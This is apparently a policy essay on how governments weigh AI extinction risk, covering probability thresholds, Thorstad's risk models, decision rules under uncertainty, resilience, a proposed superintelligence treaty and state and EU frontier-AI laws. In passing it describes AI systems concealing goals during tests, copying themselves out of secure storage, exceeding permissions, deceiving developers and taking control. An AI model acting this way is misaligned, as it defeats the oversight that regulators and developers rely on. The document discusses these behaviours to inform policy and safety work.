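The rule stops Pascal from handing over his wallet, but it works less well against the devil's swaps. Someone who maximises expected years of life and ignores every chance below 1 in a million would still accept about 13,800 swaps, leaving a ticket with only about a 1 in a million chance of working. A much higher threshold would stop the swaps much earlier, but it would also exclude many risks that people sensibly guard against. There is no natural dividing line between high and low probabilities to settle where the threshold should be.

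The rule can also exclude any risk if someone divides the outcomes finely enough. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and extinction from AI has a probability of 1 percent. An analyst could divide extinction into 10,000 scenarios according to the month, the type of system and the first country affected, each with a 1 in a million chance. Every scenario would fall below the threshold, so the rule would ignore the whole 1 percent.

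Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the planner instead rank all outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two ends of the ranking, such as the worst and best 1 in 100,000, except to break ties. The extinction scenarios are then grouped at the bottom, so almost all of their combined 1 percent probability counts. But the planner would still place no value, except as a tie-breaker, on removing a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone on Earth dies, even though this would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas consider this an especially implausible form of timidity.

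The repair also does not stop a planner from dividing a risk into short periods. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030 and 0.38 percent by 2100. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a government planning to 2030 would ignore the risk, while one planning to 2100 would have to count it. A government that kept renewing its short-term plan could ignore the risk for decades without breaking the rule.

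A probability threshold can still be useful for discarding trivial risks, since officials have limited time. To be defensible, it would have to apply to the whole risk over a long period, and officials would have to set it before they knew which risks it would exclude.

### Thorstad's model of constant risk

One can also accept expected value, count future people equally and still reject Bostrom's conclusion. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if extinction is likely in every century, humanity probably does not have a long future to protect.

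His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving secures the value of this century and the chance of all later ones, which together are worth v ÷ r. The policy is therefore worth:

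f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The initial level of risk cancels out of the expected value calculation, so any policy that halves this century's risk is worth half a century of human life.

| Risk per century | Gain in chance of survival from halving it | Centuries secured by surviving | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 | 0.5 centuries |
| 2% | 1 point | 50 | 0.5 centuries |
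| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500 | 0.5 centuries |

In this model, even eliminating this century's risk could never add more than the value of one century. A higher estimate of the risk also lowers the value of removing each percentage point. Cutting the risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk starts at 20 percent, but half a century if it starts at 2 percent.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. The change Bostrom presented as minute would therefore require cutting the risk roughly 100,000-fold and keeping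 it that low for ten million centuries.

Reducing one extinction risk is worth less when other risks are high, because someone saved from one danger may die from another. Thorstad reworked an estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent. In one version of the original estimate, the programme cost $18–$50 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost to $7,100–$20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000–$100,000. AI safety spending would lose value in the same way if engineered pandemics and nuclear war remained as dangerous as before.

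After these corrections, the figures are still large but no longer astronomical. If 10 billion people live through a century, v is a trillion years of life, and removing 1 percent of this century's risk is worth 10 billion years of life. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some versions of the biological programme would still pass their cost-benefit tests. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable.

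### If the danger passes

The assumption that supporters of Bostrom's argument most often reject is that risk stays high for ever. Many hold an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" in which it has dangerous technologies but has not yet learned to manage them. On this view, if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a low level and the future could be very long.

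*High risk, low reward* models this possibility. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

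With constant risk, the same policy would be worth 0.1 centuries. It becomes hundreds of times more valuable only if the dangerous period is short and almost no risk remains afterward.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting catastrophic risk to fall sharply. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk so far or so fast. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this claim treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

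Thorstad deliberately left out another reason, the most relevant one here, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by giving civilisation the means to control every other risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the danger from superintelligence may come only once. The risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, or people may survive its arrival and face little further risk from it.

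The reply also points out that nobody knows the yearly risk, and this uncertainty makes humanity's expected future longer. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. If there is an even chance that the true rate is ten times lower, the chance of surviving that long is about 18 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the lower rate.

According to the reply, a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival would be reasonable. Combining the lower figure with Thorstad's results gives the following value for removing a tenth of this century's risk, if lasting safety means a risk of 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries:

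0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 160 ≈ 8.1 centuries

That is about 80 times the value under constant risk, and it does not depend on a tiny probability. But when a reader asked why the figure should be 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50, the author could offer only a subjective judgement. At 0.5 percent, the value falls to 0.9 centuries. Relying on AI for safety is also awkward, because a system powerful enough to suppress every other danger could itself permanently take control away from people.

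Thorstad has therefore shown that high risk alone does not make the stakes astronomical, though he has not shown that they are small. He has also shown that anyone who claims they are astronomical needs a convincing account of how the danger ends.

### Rough estimates of enormous value

Even if the future is vast, an estimate of how much one policy would benefit it may be too weak to trust. In a 2011 blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited in Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Holden Karnofsky warned against taking expected-value estimates literally, even when they are unbiased.

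The statistical reason is that a surprising estimate may reflect a mistake instead of an exceptional opportunity. A sensible analyst combines the estimate with what is already known about similar projects and gives it less weight the rougher it is. If both the range of project values and the errors follow bell curves, the rule is:

Adjusted value = usual value + (estimate − usual value) × S² ÷ (S² + E²)

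Here S is the typical spread of project values and E is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose that most projects are worth about 1 per dollar, with a spread of 1:

Careful estimate of 10, with an error of 1: 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5  
Rough estimate of 1,000, with an error of 1,000: 1 + 999 × 1/1,000,001 ≈ 1.001

The second project looks a hundred times better on paper, but its estimate should barely change the analyst's mind.

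Bostrom's multiplication of future lives by a small reduction in risk is hard to trust as a guide to particular policies. The number of lives is a guess, and the one-in-100-million reduction is an even weaker one. A policy might also raise the risk. If there is a 51 percent chance that it lowers the risk by that amount and a 49 percent chance that it raises it by as much, the expected gain falls from 100 million lives to 2 million. That is still a large gain, but it depends entirely on a two-point difference in probability that nobody could establish.

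The case for the adjustment is much weaker if a few projects really are thousands of times better than the rest, because the bell curve it assumes practically rules them out in advance. Analysts also have no record of past extinction-prevention projects from which to estimate the usual value of such work. An analyst who assumes that no policy can be exceptionally good will dismiss every estimate that suggests otherwise, even when it is accurate.

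### How far the objection reaches into AI policy

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, so the comparison does not fit. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes decision, whatever the probability. A risk of 1 percent is 100 trillion times as likely as the mugger's promise. Someone may have good reasons to think that 1 percent is too high, but a rule for tiny probabilities would not help to settle whether the estimate is right.

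These objections also do not affect a case based on people who are already alive. Their number is known, so the stakes have a limit, and the calculation requires no assumptions about distant centuries. The value of reducing a risk also depends on the size of the risk, as it ordinarily does but does not in Thorstad's model. If extinction this century would kill 8 billion people, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk prevents 160 million expected deaths, while removing a tenth of a 2 percent risk prevents 16 million. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worthwhile for the present generation alone, and that his argument does little to challenge them.

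But a single policy may change even a large risk only slightly. The $10 billion policy in the break-even calculation needed to lower the chance that every American dies by just 2.1 in a million. The forum entry compares work on existential risk to voting, where one ballot hardly ever decides an election but may still be worth casting because so much depends on the result. A comparison with road safety brings out what is unusual about extinction:

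Road rule: each American's risk falls by 2.1 in a million, so about 700 people are saved  
AI policy: a 1 in 480,000 chance of saving all 340 million, and otherwise nobody

The road rule and the AI policy each prevent about 700 expected deaths. Road accidents happen largely independently, so the road rule will almost certainly save some lives. The AI policy will almost certainly save none, because the deaths it could prevent would all occur together in one unlikely catastrophe. A planner who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would adopt the road rule and reject the AI policy.

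That planner would face the splitting problem again, since a large safety programme consists of many measures that each do little. Judging the programme as a whole makes more sense. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, their package has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, which is well above any threshold a safety regulator could reasonably use.

Without the astronomical stakes, AI safety has to compete with other ways of helping people. Thorstad cites a GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, $10 billion would save 2 million people, although probably no malaria programme could spend that much as efficiently. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, an AI policy would have to cut the risk of extinction by 250 in a million, about 120 times the break-even figure for the US government. A policy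 can therefore meet the government's own standards for spending public money and still be a poor choice for a donor who could pay for bed nets.

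## Choosing a policy when probabilities are not agreed

Expected value and cost-benefit analysis need a probability, and experts' estimates for an AI catastrophe are too far apart for a government to adopt one without taking sides. Decision theorists have developed other rules for deep uncertainty, some of which use no probabilities while others use several at once.

To compare them, suppose a government can choose among three policies and AI will prove either safe or dangerous. The payoffs below are invented and show how much better or worse off people would be than without advanced AI. Strong safeguards reduce the benefit by 20 points if AI is safe and prevent most of the harm if it is dangerous.

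| Policy | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Development with strong safeguards | +80 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### Rules that need no probabilities

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Halting development has a worst payoff of 0, compared with −1,000 and −50 for the other options, so a government that follows maximin halts. It would still do so if safeguards gained a million points in the good case and lost only one point in the bad case, because maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes.

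Minimax regret also counts missed benefits. A policy's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If AI proves safe, a halt has a regret of 100, because unrestricted development would have paid 100. If AI proves dangerous, safeguards have a regret of 50, because a halt would have avoided a loss of 50. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is development with safeguards.

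The weakness of this rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change which of the others it selects. Suppose that safeguards would lose 150 points in the bad case instead of 50. The halt now has the smaller maximum regret, 100 against 150. Someone then proposes a crash programme that scores +200 if AI is safe and −5,000 if it is dangerous. The maximum regret of the halt rises to 200 while that of safeguards stays at 150, so the government switches to safeguards.

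The α-maxmin rule combines the best and worst payoffs, using a weight α between 0 and 1 that represents pessimism:

Score = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff

With α at 0.3, unrestricted development scores −230, safeguards 41 and a halt 0. Safeguards have the highest score for any α between about 0.02 and 0.62. Farber recommends the rule because it reduces a decision to three questions that politicians and the public can understand: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst one is, and how pessimistic to be. Officials then have to defend their pessimism openly instead of leaving it inside a technical model. But people who disagree about the probability of danger may disagree about α for the same reasons. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, though Farber describes a variant that adds the expected value of the middle outcomes, which are better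 understood.

A simpler approach is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. With a 50 percent chance of danger, safeguards have an expected payoff of 15 and are the best choice. But if the analyst lists three ways for AI to be dangerous and one way for it to be safe, the chance of danger becomes 75 percent and the halt is best, even though nothing about AI has changed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this approach essentially arbitrary.

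### Agreement without a shared probability

If p is the probability that AI proves dangerous, the expected payoffs are:

Unrestricted development: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p  
Safeguards: 80 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 80 − 130p  
Halt: 0

Unrestricted development is best if p is below about 2 percent, and a halt is best if p is above about 62 percent. Safeguards are best in between, so people whose estimates of p differ within that range can still agree on safeguards.

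Many published estimates fall within this range, including the AI experts' 3 percent in the 2022 tournament, Carlsmith's 5 percent and the worried group's 20 percent in the follow-up project. With these payoffs, anyone with one of these estimates should choose safeguards. The sceptical group in that project, at 0.12 percent, should choose unrestricted development, and MIRI's leaders, at over 90 percent, should choose a halt. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods.

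Sunstein calls it bounded uncertainty when planners know only that a probability lies within some range. If a technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, he argues, banning it would be a mistake because even the smallest benefit would exceed the cost. This reasoning fails when the range is so wide that it includes both great benefits and human extinction.

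Some economists deny that planners ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman held that people can be treated as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, a government that chooses safeguards is acting as if p were between 2 and 62 percent. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. Friedman's point is still useful as a check, because a government can ask whether it would be willing to defend the probabilities its policy implies.

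### Aversion to unknown odds

Most people dislike unknown odds even when they have no reason to think them unfavourable. In a classic experiment, one urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another contains both colours in unknown proportions. Whichever colour they have to bet on, most people choose the urn with the known mix. No single belief about the second urn can explain this, because if it had fewer red balls than blue, it would be the better urn for a bet on blue. Farber nevertheless thinks this dislike of unknown odds is often reasonable outside the laboratory. When two models of a situation give completely different answers, planners probably don't understand the situation, and both answers may be far from the truth.

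The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji turned this attitude into a rule known as smooth ambiguity aversion. The planner calculates the expected payoff under each model, applies a function that gives extra weight to bad results, and then averages across the models. Suppose that a minister gives an 80 percent chance to a model with no danger and a 20 percent chance to one in which the danger is 8 percent. Under the second model, the expected payoff is 12 for unrestricted development and 69.6 for safeguards. A minister who doesn't mind uncertainty about the models simply averages:

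Unrestricted development: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 12 = 82.4  
Safeguards: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 69.6 ≈ 77.9

A cautious minister could average the square roots instead, which penalises a policy that does badly under either model:

Unrestricted development: 0.8 × √100 + 0.2 × √12 ≈ 8.69  
Safeguards: 0.8 × √80 + 0.2 × √69.6 ≈ 8.82

The cautious minister chooses safeguards, although both ministers hold the same beliefs. Someone who thinks the sceptics are probably right can therefore still reasonably favour precautions. However, the rule requires a numerical weight for each model, and Farber notes that planners may be unable to supply one when they don't know what the possible models are. For AI, the need for weights brings back much of the disagreement the rule was supposed to avoid.

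### When the payoffs are disputed

The agreement on safeguards also depends on the payoffs, which people dispute as much as the probability. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safeguards have the highest expected value if p is | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 2.1–61.5% | Halt | Safeguards |
| Safeguards work badly and lose 600 if AI is dangerous | 4.8–11.8% | Halt | Halt |
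| All losses from dangerous AI are 100 times larger | 0.02–1.6% | Halt | Halt |
| Enforcing a halt costs 60 through recession, surveillance or conflict | Above 2.1% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The third row is relevant to the dispute over future generations. Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could still disagree about policy if only one of them counted the loss of all future lives. That person would want a halt, while the other would want safeguards. More forecasting would not resolve their disagreement.

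The second row may be the most important for policy, because researchers can do something about it. If they find evidence that safeguards work, a wider range of people can accept them. As evidence builds that safeguards fail, the choice narrows to halting or taking the risk.

### Precaution and its own worst cases

Precautionary principles call for action against a serious danger before anyone has proved how likely it is. Farber describes three versions that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. The weakest only requires regulators to consider highly unlikely catastrophes, so the −1,000 has to appear in the table. The next adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, whose size depends on its cost. Safeguards fit this version well, since they give up 20 points in the good case to avoid losing 950 in the bad one. Under the strongest version, regulators identify the worst case and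 try to eliminate it, which leads to a halt.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used three conditions from John Rawls to decide when the strongest version is reasonable. Planners must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they give up, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, almost everyone would take the second.

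With the original payoffs, these conditions support safeguards over unrestricted development, because 20 points is little to give up to avoid a catastrophe. Unless the smaller loss of 50 points is also unbearable, they don't support a halt over safeguards, because a halt would give up 80 points to avoid that loss. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety, so the second condition would fail for a halt. He also warns that earlier writers used the same reasoning against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he considers badly out of date.

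*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. It allows exceptions in some circumstances, including when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. But conventional cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating such a risk, and MIRI's estimates would imply that it does for AI.

The most serious problem with maximin is that precautions have worst cases too. Suppose AI could have produced a cure for a devastating pandemic, and the payoff without that cure is −1,000. The worst outcome of a halt is then as bad as that of unrestricted development, so maximin favours safeguards. Now suppose a less careful rival might cause the catastrophe whatever this government does. All three policies then have a worst payoff of −1,000, and maximin does not distinguish between them.

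Planners could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes. But they would choose safeguards if their list included the pandemic and a halt if it didn't, so the decision would depend on which disasters they happened to think of. They could shorten the list by setting a threshold for plausibility, but that would require at least a rough judgement of probability, which maximin was meant to avoid.

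Sunstein suggests asking instead how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by preventing it. Planners can often answer both questions without probabilities. For the original payoffs, the answers rule out unrestricted development fairly clearly but support a halt much less strongly. The concern behind maximin probably can't justify a stronger conclusion unless the planner already believes that catastrophe is likely.

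### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, identify the conditions in which it fails, redesign it to handle them and repeat the test. A very small version of this test can use the original payoffs, with three probabilities of danger and two assumptions about how well safeguards work.

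| Chance of danger | Safeguards' payoff if AI is dangerous | Unrestricted | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −50 | 89 | 79 | 0 |
| 10% | −50 | −10 | 67 | 0 |
| 50% | −50 | −450 | 15 | 0 |
| 1% | −600 | 89 | 73 | 0 |
| 10% | −600 | −10 | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | −600 | −450 | −260 | 0 |

Safeguards are the best policy, or within 16 points of it, in five of the six futures. In the sixth, where danger is likely and safeguards are weak, they fall 260 points short of the best policy. Nobody has said how likely each future is, so five in six is not the probability that safeguards will work. Planners can use the test to see where the policy needs improvement.

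For AI, the method is limited by the available models. Engineers can simulate a reservoir in a drought, but there is no comparable simulation of how a society loses control of AI. Analysts can still use the method on smaller problems, such as how a power grid would cope with faulty AI agents, and they can ask where a policy would fail even without a computer model.

### Resilience

One way to prepare for the failure of safeguards is to make society better able to absorb the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want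 defences that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping models from people who would misuse them.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples of measures that build resilience. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI. Governments can pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. By contrast, limits on who may have powerful AI rely on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that barrier to need ever stricter enforcement, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

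In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too quickly for anyone to respond. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such "normal AI accidents" once they are connected to infrastructure that is already complicated. He recommends firebreaks, such as limits on how fast an agent can act and what it can access, and fallbacks, such as a way to run the power grid without AI.

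He also argues that resilience can give a country an economic advantage. Suppose AI brings each of two countries 100 points of benefit a year, and accidents cost the leading country 98. A rival that starts five years later but has 5 percent lower accident costs has a net gain of 6.9 points a year, compared with the leader's 2, and overtakes the leader's cumulative gain about two years after starting. This may persuade governments that resist safety rules because they fear losing a race.

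Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* fits the search for robust policies. They call better early warning, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government "no regret" measures. But they admit that other resilience measures, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

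The main reply is that resilience cannot help after an irreversible event. Extinction leaves nobody to recover, and people who have permanently lost control cannot use their fallbacks. Suppose that 99 of every 100 serious accidents do 10 points of damage each and the other does 10,000. Halving the damage from those 99 would prevent 495 of the total 10,990 points, less than 5 percent. Jackson accepts this limit, sets the most extreme scenarios aside, and emphasises that he is not arguing against prevention.

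How much the reply matters depends on how a catastrophe would develop. If it grew out of smaller failures, firebreaks could stop some of those failures from becoming irreversible, and keeping people able to run essential services without AI would counter a gradual loss of control. Both measures would do much less against a sudden takeover. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that current judgements about its limits will be irrelevant. Resilience is therefore worth funding on almost any view of AI, but only someone who thinks a sudden, irreversible failure is very unlikely could rely on it alone.

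### A decision method applied to a treaty

People who expect such a failure usually want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have drafted a treaty that would bar countries from developing it or allowing work that materially advances towards it. A careless rival undermines a halt by one country alone, but the treaty would remove that problem if every capable country complied.

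*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this proposal to test a method for high-stakes decisions. Decision-makers write down what they are deciding, why they framed the decision that way, which system it concerns and what the safety argument is. They must then show that they understand each part well enough, for example by explaining what evidence would change their minds.

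The heads of government of the countries that develop frontier AI must decide jointly whether to sign the treaty. If they wrongly refuse and development continues, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt development, they lose economic, medical, scientific and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty or cheat. Barrett and colleagues describe both choices as reversible, since a country that signs could later withdraw and one that refuses could later sign.

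A decision to sign can be reversed more reliably than a decision not to sign. A country that signs can later withdraw and resume development, though at a disadvantage if others have moved ahead, while a country that waits can sign later only if no catastrophe has happened in the meantime. This is an argument for signing, but it depends on the probability of a catastrophe during the delay, so it still requires a judgement about the risk.

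Barrett and colleagues break MIRI's argument for catastrophe into four claims, from the arrival of superintelligence to the claim that the first lethal failure would be final. A government should sign a treaty only if two more claims hold, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it is needed now. Barrett and colleagues find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two far less fully. The proposal's framing also leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI, measures that one country could take alone, and other training methods that might produce safer systems.

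The method shows that someone could accept the whole argument about superintelligence and still reasonably ask why a treaty is the best response and why it can't wait. It does not produce a verdict on the treaty. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument, because superintelligence does not exist and nobody can test claims about it directly.

Their general advice for such cases is to make decisions that increase understanding, through step-by-step development or gradual deployment. Supporters of the treaty would reject part of this advice because they expect a dangerous system to conceal its goals until it can no longer be stopped. Gradual development would then bring the danger closer without warning. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether there will be warning signs that people can recognise in time.

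### Triggers and open options

If usable warnings are likely, a government can proceed in stages. It allows development up to a certain level and decides in advance which findings would rule out going further. Such a finding might be that an AI system copied itself to another computer without permission during a test, or that an incident caused more than a set level of damage. Deciding in advance helps with what *Radical Optionality* calls the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than laws can follow. It also lets officials agree on a response before a crisis.

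The original payoffs show the value of good information. At a 10 percent chance of danger, safeguards have an expected payoff of 67. A perfect test would raise this to 90 by allowing unrestricted development whenever AI was safe and a halt whenever it was dangerous. The government should therefore be willing to give up as many as 23 points for the test. Early information can also be valuable in practice. Farber cites an estimate that knowing the thresholds for abrupt climate change early could be worth as much as 3 percent of gross world product.

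A real test would make mistakes. Suppose that the government adopts safeguards and adds a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous systems in time to halt, but also wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones. In the future where safeguards did worst, with a 50 percent chance of danger and a loss of 600, this raises the expected payoff from −260 to −24:

0.5 × (0.9 × 80) + 0.5 × (0.2 × −600) = −24

This staged policy is at most 24 points behind the best alternative in each of the six futures, which makes it the most robust of the four. But if dangerous systems learn to behave well during tests and the detection rate falls to 10 percent, the payoff in the worst future drops back to −234. Because the policy's trigger depends on these tests, research into hidden goals and deception is worth more under a staged policy than under a permanent halt.

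Supporters of resilience can also use triggers, since they promise to change course if the evidence changes. Kapoor and colleagues are measuring whether AI can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. A government could decide now what it would do if reviewers began to accept such papers.

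Waiting for more evidence is not always the cautious choice. Sunstein notes that delay can turn an unknown probability into a measurable one, but that people may be harmed while regulators wait, and the missing information makes it hard to calculate whether waiting is worthwhile. Delay is easiest to defend when it preserves an option that would otherwise be lost. A company that keeps a powerful model private this year can still release it next year, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy.

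## How laws and company policies set limits on catastrophic AI risk

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have addressed catastrophic AI risk in rules that explicitly mention loss of control over AI. The rules require companies to decide in advance what would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. But none of them sets a probability of catastrophe above which a company must stop, and the states' rules mostly require companies to publish and report information.

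### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to property damage of more than $1 billion or to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

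- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The other two states adopted almost the same wording. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the phrase "more than fifty people" and lists the same three kinds of conduct. Illinois's SB 315, set out in full in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses "more than 50 people".

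An accident that kills just over 50 people meets this threshold, and extinction would be about 160 million times as deadly. Yet a company has the same duties whether its model might injure 60 people or end civilisation. The UK register's capped impact scale has a similar flaw, though its top level starts much higher, at more than 1,000 deaths.

The word "material" may matter more than the number. Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring 60 people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone:

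Accident: 0.1 × 60 = 6 expected casualties  
Extinction: 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected casualties

A company lawyer could easily judge the first risk material and dismiss the second as too unlikely. The laws don't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, so a company could exclude an unlikely catastrophe at this step without clearly breaking them.

The definition also doesn't fit a gradual loss of control well, because institutions could slowly hand over their decisions to AI without there ever being one distinct incident. All three states also exclude lawful federal government activity, which could leave out much military use of AI.

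The EU's rules do not set a minimum number of deaths for a risk to count. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act, which is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not require any deaths, so it covers the gradual scenario better than the state laws do.

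### What companies have to do

| Rules | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |

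Each state requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois delays this duty until 2028. Developers must also implement and comply with their frameworks, so a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But the company decides what the framework contains, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

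New York first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced it with a law close to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

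New York gave up its only direct limit on dangerous models, even though it also lowered the threshold of harm from 100 casualties to just over 50, which looks stricter on its own. Hochul's objection to the limit is partly fair, because the law did not specify which risks were unreasonable. But courts regularly decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and the legislature could have made the limit more specific instead of removing it.

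The amendment also narrowed what companies must report. As in California, they must now report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the OpenAI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 would probably not qualify. The original law would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of greater risk. The change matters because near misses, like the high rivers that led Dutch planners to revise their estimates, are some of the best evidence planners can get. The EU code covers some near misses, since companies must report a serious security breach within five days even if nobody is hurt, including one in which a model copies itself out of secure storage.

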